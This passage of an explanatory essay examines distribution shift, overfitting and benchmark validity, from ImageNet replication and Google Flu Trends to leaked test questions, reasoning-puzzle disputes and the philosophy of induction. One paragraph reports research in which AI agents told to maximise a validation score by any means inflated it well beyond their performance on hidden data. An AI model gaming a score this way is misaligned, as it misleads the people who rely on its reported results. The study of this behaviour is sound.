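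Other comparisons mostly favour ordinary training too. According to the review in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method in their DomainBed comparison beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than 1%, and a 2025 study found that further tuning put ordinary training ahead of all recent methods. Gardner and colleagues found that some special methods for tabular data narrow the accuracy gap between ordinary and shifted cases but reduce accuracy on the ordinary ones, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of success.

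In one of the largest recent comparisons, Dong and colleagues used 7,402 networks to test ordinary training against eight special methods for data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. The table gives average accuracy on a source left out of training, alongside the average accuracy of networks trained on that source.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the target |
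|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, from video and sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The best method gained 8.3 points on motor faults, so Dong and colleagues are too harsh there in calling the gains marginal. But picking the best of eight methods separately for each task exaggerates the gain a user could expect, because nobody knows in advance which method will do best. The method that did best on kitchen videos came last on motor faults, slightly below ordinary training. Training on the target beat the best special method in every row, often by far more than that method had beaten ordinary training.

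Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary training to hidden variables. Many special methods keep only relationships that hold in every training environment, which can discard useful information if a hidden variable changes between environments. Reddy and colleagues cite Nastl and Hardt's study of 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used all the inputs did better on both familiar and shifted data than models restricted to plausible causes of the outcome.

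A special method can still help when it is designed for the change that occurs, as with the intensive-care model that Jeanselme and colleagues built to cope with different testing patterns at weekends. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that pooling data from different sources is not the best strategy when the relation of input to outcome differs between sources and the model can be told which source a case belongs to, as with house prices in New York and Detroit. Ordinary training is a sensible default, but a diagnosed shift is a good reason to use a method designed for it.

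### Limits of attribution

Even with perfect measurements, the share of a failure we attribute to each cause can depend on the order in which we count the causes. Suppose a classifier never misjudges plain mangoes but gets 10% of speckled ones wrong. Speckled mangoes then rise from 20% to 60% of the fruit, and a change in what speckles mean raises the error on them to 50%. Overall error rises from 2% to 30%, or 28 points. The table shows three ways to divide this rise.

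| Method of accounting | Points due to changed inputs | Points due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | 4 | 24 |
| Change the relation first | 20 | 8 |
| DISDE's shared mix, with 36% speckled fruit | 13.6 | 14.4 |

Of the 28 points, 16 appear only because both changes happened together, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide them between the two. The changed relation accounts for 29%, 51% or 86% of the failure, depending on the method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the version that changes the inputs first. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* also tests for changes in the borrower population first, and attributes whatever remains to the model's decline, consistent with concept drift. That remainder includes the joint effect, and would also include any undetected measurement errors.

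Averages can also hide changes. If a new relation raises the error for one group of patients and lowers it for another, the total for "changed relation" may be close to zero. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore looks for subgroups with large losses in performance. An expert must decide beforehand how large a subgroup and its loss must be to matter, which makes it less likely that noise is mistaken for a pattern.

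DISDE is also limited to comparing two sources at a time and to errors that are averages over cases. It can't be used if the sources have no inputs in common.

Deployment cases often have no labels, and unlabelled cases can reveal a change in the inputs but not a change in how the inputs relate to the correct labels. If the stall's new variety had exactly the same mix of colours and softness as the old one, every statistic computed from the inputs and C's predictions would stay the same while C's error rose from 4% to 20%. Methods that estimate accuracy without new labels therefore have to rely on an assumption about the kind of shift.

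A few well-chosen labels can help. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, proposes estimating a model's accuracy in advance for many combinations of conditions, using labels for only some of them. A single overall accuracy figure can be very misleading. In a study Piratla cites, leading speech recognisers got 4% of words wrong for American accents and 11% to 55% wrong for Indian ones.

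Outsiders who test a language model usually can't complete even the early checks, because the developers of most leading models don't publish the training text. Without it, nobody outside the company can measure training error, be sure that a test question is new to the model, or sort questions by whether similar ones occurred in training. When the model answers wrongly, they can't tell whether it never encountered the relevant information or encountered it many times and failed to learn it. Changing the names and numbers in a well-known question can suggest whether the model had memorised the answer, but the altered question may also be harder. For the few models whose training text is published, such as OLMo, researchers can search the text to check what the model encountered.

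## Failures first blamed on the wrong cause

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every classifier they tried did worse on the new photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equivalent to about five years of progress. The evidence mostly points to a cause other than overfitting to the old test photographs, although that was the obvious diagnosis because researchers had been comparing models on them for almost a decade. Failures of flu forecasts and language models have been misdiagnosed in similar ways.

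### Overfitting to a test set

Researchers can overfit to a test set without training any model on it. If they try many models and keep the one with the best test score, part of its lead is probably luck, just as the best of 1,000 randomly completed answer sheets would beat the average by luck. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this adaptive overfitting and measure it as the model's true error on the source minus its error on the test set. This is overfitting in the narrow sense, except that people fit to the accidents of the test set by choosing between models.

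The blogger levon003 summarises Ben Recht's three kinds of overfitting. Statistical overfitting occurs because a finite test set gives a noisy estimate of a model's error. Adaptive overfitting occurs because people consult the test set too often, so the model they choose does worse on a fresh sample from the same source. Contextual overfitting is another name for failure under distribution shift. A larger test set reduces the statistical and adaptive kinds but not the contextual kind.

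### The rebuilt ImageNet

Recht and colleagues divided the drop in accuracy into three parts: adaptive overfitting to the old photographs, a systematic difference between the old and new photographs, and chance in sampling the new ones. With 10,000 new photographs, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most. They could not separate the other two using a single model, so they compared many models from different years.

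Newer models kept their lead on the new tests. If adaptive overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost much of it, because their designers had seen more test results. The ranking barely changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predates modern networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The newer model lost fewer percentage points, but its error rate nearly tripled, while the older method's didn't quite double. By either measure, there is no sign that progress on the old test was illusory.

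Recht and colleagues suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder. The makers of ImageNet had asked several paid workers whether each candidate photograph contained a certain object. The share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels.

| How they chose the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
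|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs can therefore change accuracy by 14 points, more than the drop that needed explaining. But the old test set had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements, so the matched photographs should have been no harder than the old ones.

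Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The unscreened pool contained many unclear photographs, so one with a measured frequency of 0.75 was more likely to be an unclear photograph that scored too high by chance than a clear one that scored too low. In the old test set, which its makers had already screened, the reverse was true. Matching the measured frequencies therefore produced a test set with less clear photographs than the original.

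Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged ones that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and discard any fair coin that lands tails, the two piles have identical records, but ten more flips would show the difference. In a simplified model of the ImageNet case, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the rebuilt test set has the intended mix of frequencies, where n is the number of workers per photograph and α and β describe the unscreened pool. The rest resembles that pool. With α = β = 2, the fraction is 71% for ten workers per photograph and 91% for 40.

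Forty new workers then assessed each photograph. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the rebuilt set. Correcting for this difference removed about 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Most of the drop therefore came from a measurement error made while building the test, not from the models.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from other differences between the photographs or from adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues concede that their comparison can't rule out a form of adaptive overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. Testing for it would require photographs that the makers of ImageNet had drawn at random from their own collection and kept hidden.

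### Kaggle and SQuAD

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, normally splits each hidden test set at random into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner at the end. Because both parts come from the same source, distribution shift can't explain a gap between a competitor's public and private scores.

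Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 competitions, some with more than 30,000 submissions. In most of the 34 that used accuracy as the score, average public and private accuracy were within two points of each other, and the differences went in both directions about equally. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, one had a split that wasn't random, three had between 90 and 209 examples in the public or private part, and one used recordings from only seven people.

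Many competitions showed some signs of mild adaptive overfitting, with gaps larger than chance alone would predict, especially among the top tenth of submissions. The effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test reuse, and tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples.

A replication of SQuAD, a reading test for language models, separated the two problems more directly. A model answers questions about a passage by picking out words from it, and its F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap with people's answers. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues wrote a new test from the same pool of Wikipedia articles and ran more than 100 existing models on it. Their scores differed from those on the original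 test by only 1.5 points on average. The researchers then used the same procedure on three other kinds of text.

| Source of the new passages | Average drop for models | Average drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times articles | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 points | 3.0 points |

The researchers answered the questions themselves, after practising on 500 of them. Their scores barely fell on Reddit and Amazon, so unanswerable questions can't explain most of the models' losses there. Distribution shift lowered the models' scores far more than years of competition on the same test did.

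Miller and colleagues report no evidence of adaptive overfitting, though one of their results is consistent with a small amount of it. On the new Wikipedia test, a ten-point lead of one model over another shrank to about 9.2 points on average. Adaptive overfitting would shrink leads, but it should also make the best models' scores level off, and they didn't.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, extended the comparison to more than 100,000 models and 60 distribution shifts. In most cases, a model's score on the old data predicted its score on the new data along a nearly straight line, even when all the scores dropped sharply. A standard test can therefore rank models reliably but still be a poor guide to how well they will work on other data.

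### When reusing a test set matters

A 2025 simulation by levon003 shows that adaptive overfitting is easy to produce with a small test set. Each run had 400 training examples and 100 test examples, and levon003 kept whichever of 24 model settings scored best on the test set. The chosen model's accuracy on 10,000 fresh examples was on average 1.5 points lower than its test score. The test score was too high in 73% of the 600 runs, and at least two points too high in 43%.

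This doesn't conflict with the results from Kaggle or ImageNet, because a score from only 100 examples is noisy. In one run, the chosen model had an accuracy of about 91%, and at that accuracy a score from 100 examples has a standard error of 2.9 points.

The inflation was also much smaller than it could have been. If 24 equally good models made independent mistakes, the highest-scoring one would beat its true accuracy by five to six points on average. But the 24 settings all belonged to one method and used the same training data, so the models probably made many of the same mistakes, which would reduce the inflation from picking the best score. Miller proves that similarity between models limits this kind of inflation, and finds that the models people test on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 make very similar predictions.

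Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, used 36,000 networks to measure how much tuning on the test set raises test scores. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a network with different settings, then compared the version that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing by the test set raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The ranking of network designs stayed the same on CIFAR-10, and only one neighbouring pair swapped places on MRPC.

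One suggestion is that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they say so openly. That is reasonable only if all competitors do it. On MRPC, the RoBERTa network came second when every network was tuned on validation data, scoring 86.0% to the winner's 86.2%. Tuning on the test set raised its score to 87.1%, which would have put it ahead of a winner that hadn't done the same. The experiment also covers only one random search, whereas many groups make choices based on a popular test's results over many years.

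Searching for good models with a validation set may cause little overfitting because the results of the search are simple to describe. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models on eight tasks, using a validation set to compare their attempts. Another agent, given the training data and a summary of the winning approach in at most 32 tokens, largely matched the original performance. A summary that short can hardly encode the chance patterns in thousands of validation examples.

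Bertran and colleagues also limited what the agents could learn from the validation set by telling them, after each attempt, only whether it had beaten their previous best. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation examples, that is few enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that measured and true accuracy differ by at most 4.7 points. The agents did at least as well with these yes-or-no answers as with exact scores.

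Agents that could see the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means did overfit. In 38 of the 102 cases where they set a new record, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Those gains disappeared when another agent worked from a short summary.

Leaderboards that give more detailed feedback are easier to cheat deliberately. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four collections of language model tests. They made thousands of submissions, each dividing the questions at random between two existing models, and then combined the submissions that received favourable feedback. The attack produced a false winner in 49% of trials when the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard published separate task scores for every submission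 that no earlier one had beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the earlier example of concept drift, used Google searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two longer. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg et al., 2009) presented the method, whose estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with held-out CDC figures. But in early 2013 *Nature* reported that the estimates had been more than twice the CDC's figures. A common explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu.

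In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues pointed out that Google Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011, which one winter's panic couldn't explain. They also discussed chance correlations and changes to the search engine.

Google had searched 50 million queries for those that best matched 1,152 data points. If one unrelated query in a million matched well by luck, there would be 50 such queries. The developers removed some suspicious ones by hand, including searches about high school basketball, a winter sport. Such a query can pass a test on held-out winters because basketball and flu both return every winter. It fails when flu arrives at another time of year, and the original model badly underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009. A query that tracks winter instead of flu is closer to a shortcut than to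 an accident of the sample, so even this failure may not have been mainly overfitting in the narrow sense. Google then revised the model, and its later errors were overestimates.

News coverage and changes to the search engine can both cause concept shift, because the same number of searches then corresponds to less illness. Google began suggesting additional search terms in 2011, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without an increase in flu. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. They considered changes to the search engine a more likely cause of the errors than news coverage.

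The searches still contained useful information. Lazer and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.49 for Google Flu Trends, 0.31 for a forecast from older CDC figures, and 0.23 for a combination of the two. Google adjusted its model for news coverage in late 2013, but Lazer and colleagues found that it still overestimated flu the following winter. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, got better results by refitting a model every week and including recent CDC figures. The improvement is consistent with concept shift, though the CDC figures would have helped even without it.

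Nobody outside Google could determine how much each cause contributed, because the company never published the full list of queries. It stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

### Leaked test questions

Language models can also get a high test score because the questions were in their training text. The supposed held-out error is then partly training error. This differs from adaptive overfitting, which can happen even if the questions stay secret. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) demonstrates the problem with variants of BART and T5, two small, old language models, trained on public test questions. These variants ranked high on a leaderboard without gaining comparable general ability.

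High scores on GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, came under suspicion because the questions were widely available online and models might have memorised the answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. If models had only memorised the old answers, their scores should have fallen sharply on the new problems. The largest drop was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a revised version, and the leading models showed little or no drop.

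Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that some had seen those questions in training. But the relationship was loose, so leaked questions probably weren't the only cause. Developers may also have chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores, or trained on problems written in the same style.

Keeping the questions secret may not be enough. The blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that developers now need only a description of a test to train for it, because they can pay for or generate large amounts of similar data. Doing so moves the training source towards the test. A model trained this way may do well on fresh questions of the same kind, so it hasn't overfitted in the narrow sense, but its score will still mislead anyone who takes it as a measure of wider ability.

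In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and found that scores usually fell. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced some scores by up to 65%. They took this as evidence that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Memorised questions can't fully explain the effect of irrelevant remarks, because a model that had memorised the answer could ignore them. Perhaps the models had learned that every number in a school problem matters, which is true of nearly all such problems.

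### Two disputes about reasoning

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The tests used puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't prevent the failure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

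Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which names an AI model as co-author. Lawsen pointed out that a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the test had marked models down for not solving an impossible puzzle. Lawsen also argued that the larger Hanoi puzzles required longer answers than the models could give, and that models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves.

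The objection about the river puzzle is correct, but the objection about length explains only part of the Hanoi result. A Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would need more than 300,000 tokens, far above the 64,000 limit. But models were already failing at ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the tests and found that models solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but still struggled with Hanoi at about eight disks.

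A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If the model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, and one mistake spoils the answer, its chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
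| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave each move to a separate call of a language model, had several calls vote on it, and completed a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. The models could therefore carry out every step, as long as something else kept track of the task and caught their errors. This doesn't explain why the models in the original test wrote less as the puzzles grew.

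A second dispute concerned *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), by Chengshuai Zhao, Zhen Tan and colleagues. They trained small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step, for example by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. The models were almost perfect on familiar combinations of steps, but almost none of their answers were right on a new combination of steps they had seen separately. Changing the length of the string or the format of the question also made the models less accurate. The researchers concluded that written-out reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down outside them.

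Critics such as the software engineer Sean Goedecke replied that such tiny models, trained only on letter puzzles, are weak evidence about large ones. The experiment still shows distribution shift clearly, because the researchers controlled all the training data. But a few combinations of steps may not determine how to handle a new one, which would make this a case of underspecification. A little extra training on the new combinations fixed the failures, so the models had the capacity to learn these combinations.

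Large models train on a far wider range of text, so fewer requests fall outside it. shash42 notes that these models can handle completely new phrasings and misspellings, and often new combinations of familiar tasks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far a task must be from the training data before success on it counts as generalising.

### Faulty tests and different test set-ups

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard measure of programming ability, tests whether models can repair 500 real software faults and checks each repair automatically. OpenAI withdrew its confidence in the benchmark in February 2026 (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had trained on some of the problems, which raised their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs, which lowered them.

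The two errors can offset each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can solve 70% of fresh problems. Of the 500 problems, 100 have leaked, and the model gets all of them right. Another 50 have faulty tests that reject every correct repair, so it gets none of those. It solves 245 of the remaining 350. Its score is 345 out of 500, or 69%, which is close to the true 70%. Removing only the leaked problems would lower the score to 61%, and someone might then conclude that the model had depended on memorised answers more than it had.

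A model's score can depend as much on how a test is run as on its questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When it appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results from the test's organisers, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

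The same model solved every puzzle in the adapted set-up, so the 30 points it lost in the standard one can't be fully explained by puzzles too unlike the training data, though someone who saw only the lower score might blame them. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one is a better guide to what this model can do when its users build suitable software around it.

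## The same distinctions applied to theories and beliefs

People form theories and beliefs from cases they know and then apply them to cases they don't, so a scientific theory or an everyday opinion can fail in much the same ways as a mango classifier. Philosophers worked on this problem long before anyone trained a model, and their arguments reveal unstated assumptions in the statistical definitions.

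### Hume and the assumption of no shift

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume asked why we should extend our experience to cases we haven't observed. The sun has risen every day so far, but we can suppose without contradiction that it won't rise tomorrow, so logic alone can't settle the matter. Experience can't settle it either, since arguing that nature will be uniform because it has been so far already assumes that the future resembles the past.

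In statistical terms, Hume was asking what justifies the assumption of no distribution shift. A held-out test is evidence about future cases only if they come from the same source as the training data. Formánek likewise concludes that even tests on unseen data depend on assumptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the assumption of independent draws from one distribution a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption.

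Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply to Hume. Hume thought that all such inferences rely on one principle, the uniformity of nature. Sober objects that each inference needs an assumption, but different inferences can rely on different ones, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. The mango buyer assumes that the stall still has the same supplier, and can ask the stallholder. The answer is useful only if the stallholder is honest, which is another assumption that needs justifying, and so on without end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that Sober's reply doesn't defeat the sceptic, but they find it much closer to how people justify conclusions in practice. It is also more useful, because someone can find out that the supplier has changed, whereas nobody knows how to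 check whether nature as a whole is uniform.

### Green and grue

Assuming that the future will resemble the past isn't enough to tell us what to expect. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined in 2030 or later.

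This is an extreme case of underspecification. We can find out today whether a classifier relies on cows or on grass by showing it a cow on a beach. But examining emeralds before 2030 can't tell us whether they are green or grue, so setting some aside for testing wouldn't help.

"Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the language you start from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. If the emeralds dug up in 2030 were green, they would say that emeralds had changed from grue to bleen.

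Whether there has been a shift therefore depends on which properties we expect to stay the same. Assuming that all emeralds are draws from one distribution doesn't settle the question, because we would then predict green emeralds if we record them as green and blue ones if we record them as grue. Goodman's solution favours words that people have often used in successful predictions. That describes our habits well, but it doesn't explain why emeralds should conform to them.

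### No free lunch

The counting example from Ebtekar and colleagues, in which the inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, makes a similar point. The functions that send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11 divide equally among the 19 possible values at 0. One of them is f(x) = x, which gives 0. Another is

> g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the numbers start again at 0 after 18, like the hours on a clock. The product is zero at all three observed inputs, so g fits as well as f, but it gives 9 at 0.

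Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty or bad. There are eight possible sequences of breakfasts. Any prediction rule is right on all three mornings in one sequence, on two mornings in three sequences, on one morning in another three, and on none in the last. Averaged over all eight sequences, every rule is right half the time. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorems to scientists, arguing that if two of them use different procedures to choose among learning algorithms, we have no a priori basis for preferring one's hypothesis to the other's.

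Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the average gives every sequence equal weight, which amounts to assuming a world where the past carries no information about the future. Unsurprisingly, all methods do equally badly in such a world. They accept the weaker conclusion that no method using only data does well in every situation where some other method would. This conclusion doesn't require equal weights.

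Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone can't teach us which rules to prefer, because learning how to learn is itself a learning problem and the same counting applies. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of the functions. Every day the creatures face a number, and only those whose function returns that same number survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three numbers. But if every function was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 gets a new number right on the fourth day. Selection improves the odds on new numbers only if the original population already favoured some functions over others.

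### Preventing overfitting or underfitting, but not both

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude from this that we can apparently prove in advance that a method won't overfit, or that it won't underfit, but not both. They use "overfitting" to mean a much higher error on fresh data than on training data, and "underfitting" to mean a high training error.

A small family of rules prevents overfitting if there is enough data. In the example, there are only 361 straight lines, but if the truth is g, each line is right about at most three of the 19 inputs. If all inputs are equally common, every line is therefore wrong at least 84% of the time. Another family of 361 rules contains g and would do very well, but if the truth were f, it would do as badly as the lines do on g. A family that contains every function can fit any consistent data, but then nothing guarantees low error on new data.

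The remark is right about guarantees given in advance for a limited sample, but the dilemma disappears with unlimited data from one source. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1977 that a vote among nearest neighbours approaches the lowest possible error for any distribution, as long as the number of neighbours keeps growing while their share of the sample shrinks towards zero. However, nobody can say beforehand how much data that will take.

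We can also check for both failures afterwards. They are unlikely if a small family of rules, chosen before seeing the data, fits a large sample well. A low error on 1,000 held-out cases is similar evidence for any single rule. Neither check covers cases from a different source, so Hume's question remains unanswered.

### Simplicity and accessibility

Ebtekar and colleagues' solution starts from Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all possible computer programs. A program's initial weight roughly halves with each additional bit of length. The method's total loss is at most about 100 bits more than that of any 100-bit program, however long the sequence of outcomes.

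But a program's length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the rule for grue is shorter than the rule for green. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the programs use everything the predictor already has access to, such as existing software and data. Their method then prefers accessible rules instead of simple ones. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if it contains information about the outcomes that wasn't available to the method, such as next year's sports results.

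In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that simplicity contributes anything to the method's success. The guarantee holds because the mixture gives some weight to every program, and the same mixture can be described without mentioning simplicity. The guarantee also applies only to an ideal method that no computer can carry out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that for every computable predictor, there is a sequence that follows a computable rule the predictor never learns. Such a sequence can be built by making each next outcome the one the predictor considers less likely.

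Computers can approximate the ideal of Solomonoff induction, but Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that different approximations don't always converge on the same predictions. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation if you choose the programming language to suit it, so the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction hardly narrows the choice of method.

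Accessibility is a better answer to the problem of language than simplicity, because it makes explicit that the preference depends on the predictor's situation. Ebtekar and colleagues don't claim to solve Hume's problem. They prove that no realistic alternative will do much better, but the predictions may still be inaccurate, because all the accessible rules may be bad. For people and computers with limited resources, Sterkenburg gives more practical advice, which is to find out which inductive bias a method has and what kind of problem it suits.

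### Why simpler curves can predict better

Scientists often prefer a smooth curve near their data points to a wiggly one that passes through all of them. Philosophers traditionally held that the data can't justify this preference. *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (Forster and Sober, 1994) argues that the data can justify it, using a result the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, Norton (2012) recalls this as quite a revelation, because philosophers had treated simplicity as an obscure notion that required deep insight, not something a mechanical rule could handle.

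Suppose we fit a curve with k adjustable coefficients to n points by least squares, and the noise has variance σ². In this case, Akaike's method amounts to estimating the error on new data as

> training error + 2kσ²/n

The added term corrects for the chance improvement in fit that each coefficient brings. Take 50 points with σ² = 1. A straight line (two coefficients) has a training error of 1.10, and a degree-nine polynomial (ten coefficients) has 0.85. The estimates are 1.18 for the line and 1.25 for the polynomial, so the line should predict better, even though the calculation doesn't assume that the world is simple. If the training errors were the same with 500 points, the estimates would be 1.11 and 0.89, and the polynomial should predict better.

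The same reasoning counts against ad hoc repairs. The statistician David Freedman, whom Formánek quotes, had a nightmare in which the astronomer Johannes Kepler learns modern statistics in 1600. Kepler fits the best circle to the orbit of Mars, adds a separate term for the one exceptional observation, and publishes. That term removes an error from the training data but doesn't change the prediction for any other observation. The real Kepler switched to ellipses, and Formánek notes that physical, metaphysical and religious convictions, as well as the data, influenced the choice.

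Akaike's correction addresses overfitting but not Goodman's problem. It estimates the error on new data from the same source, and it gives the same score to any two rules with the same fit and the same number of coefficients. For example, a straight line scores the same as a line that is straight up to the last observation and then bends at a fixed angle.

### Prediction and accommodation

Suppose Penny forms a theory from half the data and correctly predicts the other half, while Annie forms a theory after seeing all of it. Both theories fit all the data. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) explains why Penny's may still deserve more trust. The second half of the data was a held-out test for Penny, so passing it is evidence that she didn't overfit the first half. Annie's fit provides no such evidence, because her theory would have fitted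 the data whether she overfitted or not.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all theorists overfit, and that an overfitted theory predicts the second half of the data correctly 10% of the time, compared with 80% for a sound theory. Penny's successful prediction then raises the probability that her theory is sound from 50% to 89%, while the probability for Annie's theory stays at 50%.

Penny's advantage disappears if we know that Annie guarded against overfitting, for instance with Akaike's correction. Annie's theory may even be better than Penny's, because she used more data. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that fitting a theory to known facts is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting.

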